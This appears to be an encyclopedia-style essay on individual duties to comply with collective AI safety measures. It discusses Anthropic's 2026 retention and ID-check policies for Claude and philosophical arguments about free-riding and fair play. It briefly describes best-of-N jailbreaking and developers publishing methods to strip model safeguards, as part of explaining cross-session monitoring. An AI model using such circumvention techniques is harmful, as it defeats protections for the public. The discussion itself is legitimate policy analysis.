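# Individual obligations to comply with collective AI safety measures

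## What collective AI safety measures ask of a person

A collective AI safety measure is a safety rule or programme that depends on many people or firms taking part. Examples include identity checks, joint halts to dangerous work, and shared monitoring, in which AI companies record what people do with their models and review the records for signs of dangerous use. A company acting alone can make its own model harder to misuse, but an attacker it turns away can try a rival's model. If it halts dangerous work alone, other companies can continue theirs.

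Collective AI safety measures raise the question of whether each person they reach is morally or legally bound to take part. Philosophers have debated the same question about taxes, voting and vaccination. Some say the duty depends on the difference one person's participation makes. Others base it on fairness to those who already carry the burden, or on the authority of a collective decision. Still others hold that nobody owes such cooperation without having agreed to it. They disagree most when other people do not comply, or when a government wants to compel those who refuse.

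Users of Claude, the AI models sold by the American company Anthropic, faced two such measures in 2026. One required the company to keep a record of what they did with its strongest models, and the other required some of them to prove who they were.

### What the measures demand, and of whom

Being monitored takes the least effort. Users carry on as before while the provider stores their conversations and searches them with software. But monitoring reduces their privacy and sometimes breaches a confidence owed to someone else. If a hospital clerk pastes a patient's notes into Claude, the stored record covers the patient as well as the clerk, even if the patient has never used AI.

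To prove their identity, a person has to submit a document or a photograph of their face before continuing. This requirement applies to ordinary users and to independent developers, who build their own software on a company's model or train models outside the large companies.

Reporting dangers takes more initiative. This responsibility falls most heavily on employees of AI companies, who see failures that outsiders cannot and may lose their colleagues' trust or their jobs for speaking up. It also falls on developers who discover a way around a model's safeguards. Companies already have some legal reporting duties. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions that AI providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material.

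The obligation not to build or publish something falls mainly on developers and researchers. Someone who has worked out how to strip the safeguards from a model may have to keep the method private, since nobody can recall it once others have copied it. Companies sometimes withhold their models too. NDTV reports that Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026 but shared it only with around 50 vetted organisations, for defensive security work, because it feared that criminals would use the model to hack critical infrastructure.

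Stopping work is the hardest demand, and it would fall mostly on employees. An engineer who stops her project may lose pay and standing while a rival's engineers continue. Governments can also impose a stop. NDTV reported that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, and that the company complied by suspending access for everyone. That order interrupted a service at one company, whereas a joint halt would require many companies to stop development at once. Citizens would take part mainly by supporting the halt, paying for its enforcement and going without products it delayed.

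Monitoring and identity checks burden many harmless people to find a few dangerous ones. Requirements to refrain from work or stop it burden people whose own work may be dangerous. An argument that settles one of these cases may not settle the other.

### Anthropic's 30-day retention rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its "Mythos-class" models for 30 days. The class then consisted of Claude Mythos 5, available only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards and on general sale. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says the data is kept because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Software that checks each message and then discards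 it can miss this pattern, as well as an espionage or extortion campaign spread over many sessions.

The rule changed nothing for most individuals, because Anthropic already kept conversations on its consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max) for safety purposes. The rule newly affected organisations with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the provider does not store prompts or responses after processing a request. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the requirement overrode agreements such customers had already negotiated, and that they could not opt out for traffic to these models.

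For the newly covered organisations, Anthropic employees could open a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small set of approved reviewers read these conversations using tools that prevented copying or export, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic automatically deleted data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. A later version of the policy, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is somewhat looser. It gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of what can lead to human review, and it also exempts from deletion anything the automated systems have flagged.

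Data retention was voluntary in that no one had to use a Mythos-class model. An organisation could leave its settings alone and stay with other Claude models, or turn retention on in a single workspace. But refusing retention meant going without Mythos-class models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted their internal use. The choice also belonged to the organisation, so an employee whose firm turned retention on could opt out only by avoiding the tool at work.

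The large customers objected, and they could switch to a competitor. In August OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, promised to keep offering zero retention to eligible customers and previewed a system that looks for misuse across related interactions without letting its staff see the content. On 1 September Anthropic published *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the plan for a system it had worked out with more than 100 customers. That system reached public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

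The option keeps the 30-day retention period but changes who holds the records. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, customers can keep them in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, makes occasional 15-minute scans for signs of sophisticated attacks. If a scan finds something, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert. The customer's alert includes details of the exchange, and the customer decides what to do. Anthropic cannot open the related data. Meanwhile, some eligible customers may use the Fable models with no retention for their own internal applications, though Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this as temporary and adds that real-time safety filters still check all traffic.

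This settlement matters to the question of duty for two reasons. First, it went to commercial customers, who had lawyers and could use another supplier, while the terms for people on consumer plans stayed the same. Second, it requires more of the customer. Under the June rule, an organisation took part by letting Anthropic keep the data, but a customer that holds its own records has to read the alerts and act on them. That works well when a thief has stolen the firm's credentials, and less well when the firm itself is causing the problem.

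### Identity checks on Claude users

The same company began asking some Claude users for identity documents in 2026. Claude was the first major AI chatbot to require them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude*, which noted that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini did not.

Users can't easily know in advance whether they will be asked to verify their identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that a request may appear when someone tries to use "certain capabilities", during routine integrity checks, or under other safety and compliance measures. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a narrower account from a company spokesperson in June, who said that the new privacy terms concerned a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned,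 and let them appeal. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*, a Russian-language report from later in the year, says that suspicious activity prompts the requests and that some are spot checks.

An individual needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Under the privacy policy in force since 8 July, the data for consumer accounts may also include facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a face that software can match against another image. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the documents. Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform, for instance to decide an appeal, and says it does not train models on them.

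A separate age check collects much less information. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, a person whose account the company disabled because it suspected they were under 18 can choose to have software estimate their age from a selfie. They don't have to provide a document, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. Age is easier to establish than identity, so the comparison proves little about what an identity check must collect, but it does show that the designer of a check has some control over how much people must give up to pass it.

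The privacy policy, as NDTV quotes it, describes the data Anthropic will collect "if you choose to do so". Anthropic's help page explains what to do after a failed check (try again, use another document, ask for help) and names no penalty for declining one. Reports from users suggest that people who decline can lose access in practice. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* says that people may be unable to send requests until they finish the check. In a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric data, José Enrique Ortiz Colón alleges that the company made him upload his driving licence to get his account back, according to Sostav's *Claude обвинили в незаконном сборе биометрических данных пользователей*. He also wants to represent other Illinois residents. *Anthropic Hit With BIPA Suit Over Facial Data Disclosures* (Hanson, 2026) summarises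 his complaint as being that Anthropic did not tell users in writing how long it would keep their face scans. No court had ruled on these claims when the reports appeared.

Complying does not guarantee access either. The Insider describes a man living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, who regularly used the company's coding tool for work. He verified his identity with a Russian passport and lost his account immediately afterwards, two days after paying for another month. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page said that an account could be banned if it was opened from an unsupported country. That might explain the case of a second user, who seems to have been in Russia, but it does not obviously explain the first. The reasons remain unconfirmed, and both stories rest on the users' own posts.

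The identity check is voluntary in the sense that a person may decline it and go without the service. How much that choice means depends on the alternatives. While rivals ask for less, a user who objects can easily leave. If every company with a capable model imposed the same check, the user would have to give up capable models altogether. This is a difficulty for collective measures in general, because they protect best when people have no alternative, which is also when a person's agreement means least.

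### Public goods and free-riding

The usual argument for asking the objector to take part, even if others will, begins with the idea of a public good. A public good, such as flood defences, benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to produce it. If monitoring stops an attack on a city's hospitals, it also protects patients who refused to let anyone store their prompts, and the providers cannot protect only those who agreed.

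Free-riding is enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. The temptation is strong in large groups, where each person can see that the outcome hardly depends on them. But not everyone who refuses to join is free-riding on purpose. A lawyer who keeps her clients' files out of a monitored system may be honouring a duty to them, and another person may stay out because he thinks the programme does no good.

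Firms face the same temptation. When Anthropic introduced its retention rule, it acknowledged, in a passage that Metz quotes, that the policy carried real risks for its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". A company that accepts unpopular monitoring loses customers, while its rivals share the safety benefits. OpenAI's later conduct does not clearly fit this pattern of free-riding, since it was building its own monitoring system. Monitoring can also serve a firm's own interests, since Anthropic offers it partly as a way for customers to learn that someone has stolen their credentials.

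Some public goods require a minimum number of participants, while others grow with each one. If ten people are needed to push a stalled lorry, nine achieve nothing and an eleventh adds nothing. This is a threshold good. A cleaner river is a gradual good, because it improves slightly with each household that stops dumping waste in it. A joint halt to AI development is close to a threshold good, because one large company that carries on may defeat its purpose. Monitoring is harder to classify. Each additional account under review gives attackers one fewer place to hide, which suggests a gradual good. But if attackers can easily move to a provider that does not monitor, most of the protection may come only when nearly all providers take part.

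### Moral, legal and enforceable duties

"Someone ought to join a measure" can mean several things. A moral duty, such as keeping a promise to a friend, applies regardless of the law. Moral duties are often pro tanto, meaning they have weight but other reasons can outweigh them, as a medical emergency outweighs a promise to meet for lunch. A legal duty is one that a law in force imposes, and it may or may not match a moral duty.

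A duty is enforceable if others, usually the state, would be justified in compelling a person to perform it. A government can have the power to compel people without being justified in using it. Most people think it is wrong for a friend to break a promise to meet for lunch, but they would be appalled if the police intervened. A state may, however, enforce parents' duty to feed their children.

Anthropic's two measures impose no general legal duty on users. They are conditions that a private company attaches to a product, and the Illinois law in the Colón case places its obligations on the company. Users might still have a moral duty to accept such conditions, but that would not show that a state may force them to.

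### An invented example

Later arguments, some with calculations, return to the following invented case. Ten million people use a capable AI model. One hundred of them intend serious harm, and nobody knows which hundred. The companies that offer the model propose a shared monitoring programme. They would store everyone's prompts and outputs for a limited time, run software that looks for suspicious patterns across sessions and accounts, and have a small staff read whatever the software flags. The case leaves open how often the software would catch a culprit or flag an innocent person, and how much damage one attack would do.

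What the records contain depends on whether people can decline to join. If joining is optional, the hundred will presumably stay out, and the records will hold only harmless people's conversations. A harmless user who joins then helps only indirectly, by leaving fewer unrecorded users among whom the hundred can hide. If joining is compulsory, the records include the hundred's conversations, along with whatever everybody else has typed to the model in confidence.

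## The view that the duty depends on the difference one person makes

On this view, a person must comply with a collective measure when she can expect her compliance to do enough good to justify the burdens it imposes. Small chances of doing good count in proportion to their probability, so a one-in-ten chance of sparing someone ten hours of pain is worth as much as sparing someone one hour for certain. Philosophers multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and call the sum the expected value of the act.

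The view suits consequentialists, who hold that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. But almost everyone gives results some weight, and a person about to let a company store her prompts may reasonably ask whether this will help anyone.

In a large group, one person's compliance often seems to make no difference. George Klosko, a political philosopher, gives the example of a taxpayer named Greene whose few thousand dollars would make no perceptible difference to a national budget of more than a trillion, though Greene's family could use the money. A harmless user of an AI model can reason the same way about adding her prompts to a database that covers millions of people.

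### A Sunday drive

The best-known defence of this reasoning concerns climate change. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) asks whether it is wrong to take a gas-guzzling car out on a Sunday just for fun. He considers the moral principles that might condemn the drive and concludes that no defensible one gives individuals an obligation to cut their emissions. Even the principle that it is wrong to harm others does not clearly condemn the drive. Climate change happens on such a large scale that one drive seems to make no difference to it, so it is hard to name anyone the driver harms.

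In *It's Not My Fault* he denies only that the driver has broken an obligation. He allows that it is morally better not to waste fuel, that people may be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving, and that regular offenders should perhaps feel ashamed.

If the argument works for driving, it works even better for an innocent person who refuses monitoring. The driver adds some carbon dioxide to the air, while the refuser creates no danger herself and only weakens a protection very slightly. The argument is much weaker for a developer who publishes a working method for removing a model's safeguards, because he may do serious harm on his own, unless someone else would have published it anyway.

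Citizens who support a joint halt face the same difficulty as the driver. Nefsky points out in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that one person's signature on a petition or presence at a protest is as unlikely to change a government's decision as one drive is to change the climate.

### Small chances of a large effect

The British philosopher Derek Parfit had already attacked this way of thinking in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on mistakes in moral arithmetic. One mistake is to ignore tiny chances when the stakes are high. A nuclear engineer should certainly worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, even though it may be silly to worry about the same chance of killing one person. Parfit reasoned similarly about voting, since one vote is very unlikely to decide an election but could benefit a whole country if it does.

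He also rejected the simple solution of crediting each member of a group with an equal share of the good the group does. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Each is credited with five lives, so the fifth rescuer would seem to do more good by staying than by leaving to save one other person. Yet if she leaves, the other four still save all 25, and she saves one more.

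For some cases, Parfit considered the idea that an act might be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference alone. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan is wary of this idea. Even if a group has a duty to act differently, it is unclear what an individual member should do when that duty conflicts with the member's own duties.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) relies on small chances instead. He imagines a butcher who orders chickens from a factory farm in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every twenty-fifth prompts the butcher to order another crate. A shopper who doesn't know the count therefore has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. On average, she causes one chicken to suffer, as if the butcher had ordered a replacement for hers alone. The same is true of a crate of any size, because if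 it holds T chickens, the chance is 1 in T and the harm is T chickens' suffering.

Strictly, whether a buyer makes a difference depends on the day's total. If 67 people buy chickens, even the fiftieth buyer makes no difference, because without her the next customer would have triggered the order. If the total is an exact multiple of 25, fewer chickens would have suffered had any one of the buyers stayed away. The chance of being in such a group is still 1 in 25.

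This reasoning assumes that the shopper doesn't know how many chickens others will buy. Kagan accepts that if she somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy one that day, her purchase would harm no chickens, and his only objection would be to the example it set.

Some harms seem to build up without any such trigger. In a case that Kagan adapts from Parfit, a thousand people each control a switch that increases the current through a victim by a seemingly unnoticeable amount, but all thousand switches together cause agony. Kagan argues that the increases cannot all be unnoticeable. With no switches on, the victim says that he is not in pain. If no single switch ever changed how he felt, he would have to say the same after the thousandth. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel, and each person who flips a switch risks flipping that one.

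Mark Budolfson, another American philosopher, accepts that such triggers exist but thinks Kagan has the odds wrong. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, Budolfson (2018) describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. Given this history, a customer has almost no chance of being one of exactly 18,001 buyers, and certainly far less than the 1 in 5,000 chance at which her purchase would lead to one extra shirt on average.

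Budolfson thinks real markets resemble Richard's business. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat that goes out of date and ends up as dog food, and this slack absorbs the effect of a single purchase before it reaches a farm. Someone who turns off the lights at home likewise reduces the voltage in her street by an amount the power company cannot measure.

Budolfson objects that consequentialists themselves believe people ought to cooperate in many of these cases, and that expected value fails to explain why. He does not infer that people may do as they like. But in a separate manuscript he also defends the familiar idea that nobody has to do something she knows to be both burdensome and futile.

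### The chance of being decisive

Kagan and Budolfson disagree about how likely one person's choice is to change the outcome. Suppose a safety measure protects a group of 101 people only if at least 51 of them comply. The choice of one member, Ruth, changes the outcome only if exactly 50 of the other 100 comply. If each of the others independently complies with probability p, the chance of this is the number of ways to choose 50 people from 100, multiplied by p⁵⁰ × (1 − p)⁵⁰.

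On the expected-value view, it is worthwhile for Ruth to join if this chance multiplied by the total benefit to the group is greater than what she gives up by joining. The last column of the table assumes that joining takes her one hour.

| Probability that each other person complies | Chance that Ruth is decisive | Total benefit that would justify her hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 8% | about 13 hours |
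| 0.6 | about 1% | about 97 hours |
| 0.7 | about 1 in 77,000 | about 77,000 hours |

If each of the others complies with probability 0.5, Ruth should join as long as success would save each of the 101 people at least about seven and a half minutes. At 0.6 it would have to save each of them nearly an hour, and at 0.7 about a month, because the measure will probably succeed without her and she is less likely to be decisive. At 0.4 her chance of being decisive is about 1%, the same as at 0.6, because the measure will probably fail whatever she does.

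These figures assume that Ruth knows how likely the others are to comply. If she has no idea, and every number of other compliers from 0 to 100 seems equally likely to her, her chance of being decisive is 1 in 101. The expected benefit of her joining is then exactly an equal share of the total benefit, as in Kagan's argument about chickens.

In larger groups, a person's chance of being decisive can depend enormously on how much she knows about what others will do. Suppose 501 of 1,001 people must comply. If Ruth knows that each of the others complies with probability 0.6, her chance of being decisive is about 3 in 100 billion. If she thinks that probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, her chance is about 1 in 400. Kagan is therefore roughly right about people who know little of what others will do, and Budolfson about people who know a lot. Richard's customer had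 years of sales figures, but the first people to join a new monitoring programme have no comparable data, so they have less excuse for assuming that their choice won't matter.

A joint halt involves far fewer participants if we count companies. Suppose that six companies could build a dangerous model and that the halt fails if any of them carries on. The sixth company's decision settles the outcome 59% of the time if each of the other five will stop with probability 0.9, but only about 3% of the time if that probability is 0.5. A company therefore has a much stronger reason to stop if it expects its rivals to stop.

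### Doing enough, and helping

Even where the expected-value calculation favours cooperation, it may require too much. Nefsky imagines two people. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV for fun on most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning, travels mostly by bike and public transport, and occasionally drives an old car to the woods to go hiking. Nefsky thinks a good theory should imply that Lavish is at fault and Green is not. But one of Green's drives may produce the same emissions as one of Lavish's and give its driver the same pleasure. The two drives then have the same expected value, so the calculation implies that either both are wrong or neither is.

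Budolfson argues that if one car trip pushes the world's emissions past some dangerous level, other people's trips would have done so a fraction of a second later. John Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a tiny delay could change where a storm strikes or how severe it is. Nefsky answers that the delay is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, so the two chances cancel out. She accepts that there is a very small chance of harm, because global emissions might peak at exactly a dangerous level, in which case every trip would have mattered.

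The same problem can arise with AI safety measures. One user refuses all monitoring, while another accepts it for all her work but keeps one unmonitored account for questions about her illness. If we assess one account at a time, monitoring the second user's private account may have at least as much expected benefit as monitoring any one of the first user's accounts. A consequentialist can try to distinguish the two cases by appealing to the value of medical privacy, but must judge them alike if the burden of monitoring happens to be equal.

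Nefsky believes we need to treat the duty as "imperfect". An imperfect duty, such as the duty to give to charity, requires a person to do enough over time but lets her choose when. This kind of duty fits some contributions to AI safety, such as helping to test safeguards or supporting a political campaign. It fits a joint halt badly, because a halt requires a company to stop dangerous work every day, not just on most days.

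Nefsky also questions Kagan and his critics' shared assumption that an act does nothing towards an outcome unless it might make a difference to it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a woman voting for Hillary Clinton who sees her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory, although it almost certainly won't decide the election. If pressed, the woman may say instead that she is expressing support or doing her duty as a citizen. Nefsky thinks her first view was right, because a person can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as it might fail to happen at least partly because too few people act as she does.

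This view explains why someone might have reason to join a monitoring programme whose success is uncertain, even if her joining turns out not to decide the outcome. It also implies that she loses this reason once enough other people are certain to join.

Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, doubts that helping in Nefsky's sense gives anyone a reason to act. If the outcome will be the same either way, it is fair to ask why a person should bother to be among those who helped produce it. Howard Nye (2024) and his co-authors argue that the strength of a person's reason to contribute should be proportional to the expected benefit of her contribution. Nefsky may well show that the Clinton voter is not foolish, but a patient deciding whether to expose her medical questions also needs to know how strong her reason is, and she cannot work that out from the idea of helping alone.

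### What innocent people add to a monitoring programme

Suppose, in the invented case of the ten million users, that monitoring is optional and none of the hundred dangerous users joins. Innocent people who join then help mainly by making a refusal to join stronger evidence that a user is dangerous.

Before anyone joins, 1 user in 100,000 is dangerous. If half the innocent users join, about 5 million people remain outside, and 1 in 50,000 of them is dangerous. If 99% join, about 100,000 people remain outside, and about 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. If 99.9% join, about 1 in 100 of those outside is dangerous.

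To estimate how much one person's participation matters, suppose the companies can closely examine 1,000 of the people who declined, chosen at random, and that they recognise every dangerous person they examine. If half the innocent users took part, the companies would have about a 1-in-50 chance of finding at least one of the hundred dangerous people. If 99% took part, they would find one on average.

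One more innocent participant improves these results very slightly. When half the innocent users have joined, she adds about 1/250,000,000 of a discovery. When 99% have joined, she adds about 1/100,000, some 2,500 times as much. If taking part burdens her as much as losing an hour, it is worthwhile at 99% provided catching one culprit spares other people at least 100,000 hours of loss, or about eleven years of one person's time. A serious attack on a hospital could easily cause a greater loss than that. At 50%, catching the culprit would have to spare them more than 28,000 years.

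Here each person's reason to join grows as more people join, so the duty is weakest at the start, when the programme most needs participants. The reverse is true for Ruth, whose participation matters less once most people are sure to join.

The same arithmetic also counts against the programme. Even when 99% of innocent users have joined, about 999 of every 1,000 people who haven't are innocent. They might include lawyers protecting their clients' files or patients who prefer to keep an illness private. As participation rises from half to 99%, the chance that the companies will investigate any one of them rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 100. Each person who joins adds a little to the suspicion of those who don't, and a calculation of the difference that person makes has to include this harm, apart from the question of whether it is fair. Some of the lawyers and patients will presumably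 give in and join, which makes the rest more likely to be investigated.

The benefit also depends heavily on the hundred staying out. If they understood the companies' reasoning, they could join with harmless-looking accounts and do their real work elsewhere. Declining to join would then reveal little about anyone, and innocent people would have given up their privacy for almost no benefit.

### The NHS COVID-19 app

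Researchers have measured the benefits of a voluntary public health programme that also needed wide participation. The NHS COVID-19 app, launched in England and Wales in September 2020, used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other. If a user tested positive and agreed to contact tracing, the app told the owners of phones that had recently been near hers to isolate.

In a 2021 study in *Nature*, Wymant and colleagues estimated the effect of the app's first three months in two ways. They modelled the infections that alerts had prevented, taking into account that about 6% of the people who received an alert later tested positive. They also compared neighbouring local authorities that were otherwise similar but differed in how many people used the app. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, a summary from SPS, the NHS's pharmacy service, reports an estimate of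 284,000 cases averted from the model and 594,000 from the comparison, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000 for the latter. Each additional percentage point of users reduced cases by 0.8% on the first method and by 2.3% on the second.

The app achieved this even though far from everyone used it. Briers (2021), in *NHS COVID-19 app*, a presentation by its lead scientist, reported more than 21 million installations and at least 16.5 million active users among about 48 million eligible adults. Roughly 29% of those adults had no smartphone that could run it. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, give a lower figure of about 13.5 million active users from mid-December 2020, when the recorded data became more reliable. They estimate that contact tracing through the app averted about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its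 first year, with a plausible range of 450,000 to 1.4 million for cases.

These estimates come from observation, and people in areas with many app users may have been more careful in other ways. Matching neighbouring areas only partly deals with that. Better evidence comes from late October 2020, when the app's developers changed its settings so that each positive test set off 2.9 times as many alerts. Kendall and colleagues report that the estimated preventive effect rose by a similar factor, between 2.4 and 2.8. That rise is hard to explain by users' caution.

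The benefit is gradual in the sense that matters to the expected-value view, because more users meant fewer cases well before most people had joined. A rough estimate of its size follows from the published figures. England and Wales have about 59 million people, so one percentage point of the population is about 590,000 users. There were about 1.9 million recorded cases in the period, so a 0.8% reduction is about 15,000 cases, or one fewer case for every 40 extra users. A 2.3% reduction is one fewer case for every 14 extra users.

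An innocent person who joins an optional AI monitoring programme does far less good than an infected person who uses a contact-tracing app. The app user can warn people who sat near her on a bus, but the innocent person's prompts contain nothing to warn anyone about. Using the app is more like reporting a flaw in a model's safeguards, because in both cases the person taking part has information that others need.

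Users also had to do more than install the app. Kendall and colleagues found that between 71% and 88% of active users had contact tracing switched on, and they estimate that only 40% to 55% of those who tested positive agreed to let the app alert their contacts. Going by *Nature*'s figure of 6%, most people who received an alert were probably not infected, even allowing for infections that no test detected. On the expected-value view, almost anyone with a suitable phone had good reason to install the app and to share a positive result, which took a few minutes. Whether someone also had to stay at home after an alert depended on how likely she was to be infected and on what she, or anyone relying on her, would lose by her staying at home.

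## The view that each person owes a fair share

Suppose so many people have joined a monitoring programme that one more harmless user joining would change nothing. Those who joined may still call such a user a free-rider if she stays out, without claiming that she has made anybody less safe.

Philosophers who think the complaint can support a duty mostly appeal to fairness. Others derive a similar duty from the justice of an institution or from what people ought to do together.

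### Fair play

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the basic idea in 1955. When people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their liberty, those who follow the rules have a right to the same restraint from others who benefit. The participants owe this restraint to one another, even if officials enforce the rules.

In 1964 the philosopher John Rawls developed the idea into a duty of fair play. Simmons (1979) explains in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* that Rawls had in mind a just scheme that benefits everyone in it but needs nearly everyone to cooperate, with some sacrifice from each. Anyone who accepts the benefits must then do her part, even if she could get them without doing so. *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness* (Arneson, 2011) gives the example of a valley whose farmers take turns guarding against bandits. A farmer who never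 took a turn would still be safer because his neighbours stood guard.

Fair play most strongly supports an obligation to comply in cases where the expected-value view gives little reason to. On the expected-value view, Ruth, the member of a group of 101, had hardly any reason to comply when the measure was almost certain to succeed without her. According to fair play, that is when she most clearly owes her hour, because the others are giving theirs and she shares in the result. But the principle gives nobody an obligation to start a programme, because refusing a burden is unfair only to people who have already taken one on.

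Philosophers who accept some version of the principle disagree about whether a person must comply when her compliance would do no good. Simmons imagines a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents watered. He thinks a resident who waters anyway takes unfair advantage of those who go without. Arneson disagrees about a similar rationing scheme. Free-riders usually harm the others, who have to contribute more to make up for them. But if a person's restraint would benefit nobody, Arneson thinks she wrongs no one by enjoying the scheme's benefits without restraining herself.

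Simmons seems right about the lawns. The town can allow some evening watering, and most residents would presumably like to do it, so someone who waters takes an exemption that her neighbours have given up. She needs a reason why it should go to her. A user who refuses monitoring also takes an exemption that others might like. In her favour, nobody else has to give up more privacy to make up for her refusal.

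### Nozick's loudspeakers

The American libertarian Robert Nozick rejected the whole principle in 1974. In his best-known example, your neighbours set up a public-address system and assign each of the 365 adults, including you, one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories. You sometimes open the window and enjoy what you hear, and after 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up your day, especially if you would rather have no broadcasts at all than spend a day on them. He argues that neither a person nor a group can create an obligation by giving someone benefits they didn't ask for and then asking for something in return.

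Nozick considered limiting the principle to cases in which each person gains more than she gives. He asked why, even then, someone who barely enjoys the broadcasts should owe as much as someone who loves them. Simmons answers that a fair share need not be an equal share. A person who gets little from the system might owe an hour, while an enthusiast might owe a day and a half.

Simmons agrees that you owe nothing in Nozick's example, but he thinks this is because you received the benefits without accepting them. He contrasts this with a case in which a neighbourhood digs a well because its piped water is polluted. Jones votes against the well, refuses to pay and then takes water from it every night. He never agreed to the scheme, but he owes his share because he went out of his way to get its benefits.

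Simmons calls water from the well a "readily available" benefit, because Jones could easily do without it. Police patrols provide an "open" benefit, which a person can avoid only by rearranging her life or leaving the area. Simmons thinks a person can accept an open benefit, but only by taking it willingly and knowingly. She has to understand that it comes from other people's cooperation and think it is worth the burden of contributing. Willie, another of his characters, enjoys his neighbourhood's tidy gardens but would rather live among ugly ones than spend his weekends gardening. The neighbours call him a free-rider. Simmons thinks they are mistaken, because Willie is no different from a salesman who works on their streets all day and enjoys the same view.

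A monitored AI model provides both kinds of benefit that Simmons distinguishes. Access to the model is a readily available benefit, which a user accepts when she signs in. Safety from attacks on hospitals is an open benefit. Most users probably think of data retention as one of a company's terms of sale, if they think about it at all. If so, on Simmons's account they have not accepted the safety as a product of other users' cooperation, and they owe those users nothing for it.

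### Benefits nobody can refuse

Arneson replies that it makes no sense to ask whether the farmer has accepted protection from bandits, because the farmer cannot refuse it. He limits the principle to goods that are hard to withhold from any member of a group, where the providers could not realistically have negotiated with each person beforehand. This limit excludes many of Nozick's smaller examples. A stranger who thrusts a book into someone's house and demands payment, for instance, could have asked first, so the book is a gift.

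A free-rider can wrong others without bad intentions. If I take your car without permission, I wrong you even if I mean no harm, though I may deserve less blame. Arneson adds that people can exploit others passively. If robbers break open a cash register and the money lands in my lap, I do wrong by keeping it. The comparison is imperfect because I can give the money back, while the farmer can't return his safety and can only pay for it.

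The philosopher Garrett Cullity objects that people can free-ride on goods that are easy to withhold. In his example, train passengers are trusted to put a dollar in a box, and one doesn't. Arneson answers that the honest passengers provide a benefit besides the ride, which is a low fare, because the railway doesn't need inspectors. The railway can't withhold that benefit from anyone who rides. Similarly, an AI company can deny its model to anyone who refuses its terms, so it doesn't need the principle of fair play to explain why a user must accept them. Anything she owes other users has to come from the safety they provide, which the company can't withhold.

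Like Simmons, Arneson believes that a scheme creates such debts only if its participants mean to cooperate. But he is less strict about what counts, since he thinks it may be enough that people would intend to cooperate if they understood what they were doing. A monitoring programme whose purpose is hidden in its terms of service depends heavily on this looser standard to create these debts, while one whose purpose is explained to users depends on it much less.

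In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* (1987), George Klosko objects that Nozick's examples all involve things people can easily do without. He replaces the loudspeakers with defence. The rulers around a small territory announce that they will massacre its people, so the people introduce compulsory military service. One resident never asked for the scheme and would prefer to go about his business, but Klosko thinks he obviously has to serve unless he has a weighty excuse, such as poor health or a conscientious objection. Klosko reaches the same conclusion about limits on driving when pollution is making it hard to breathe, and about limits on household water when a drought threatens the harvest.

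Klosko holds that people must contribute to a scheme providing such goods if it meets three conditions. The goods must be worth what it takes to provide them. They must be "presumptively beneficial", meaning we can presume that everyone in the community needs them for an acceptable life. And the scheme must share its benefits and burdens fairly. When a good is indispensable, the need for it overrides a person's usual right to decide whether to join.

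According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), Simmons has since complained that this is not really a theory of fairness and that Klosko relies on an unstated duty to help supply essential goods to the people nearby. Klosko had pointed out that the resident's obligation depends on what his neighbours do, which is one sign that fairness does play a part. Both can be partly right, since the threatened massacre explains why defence matters so much and the neighbours' service explains why this resident can't leave it to them.

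### Testing the monitoring programme

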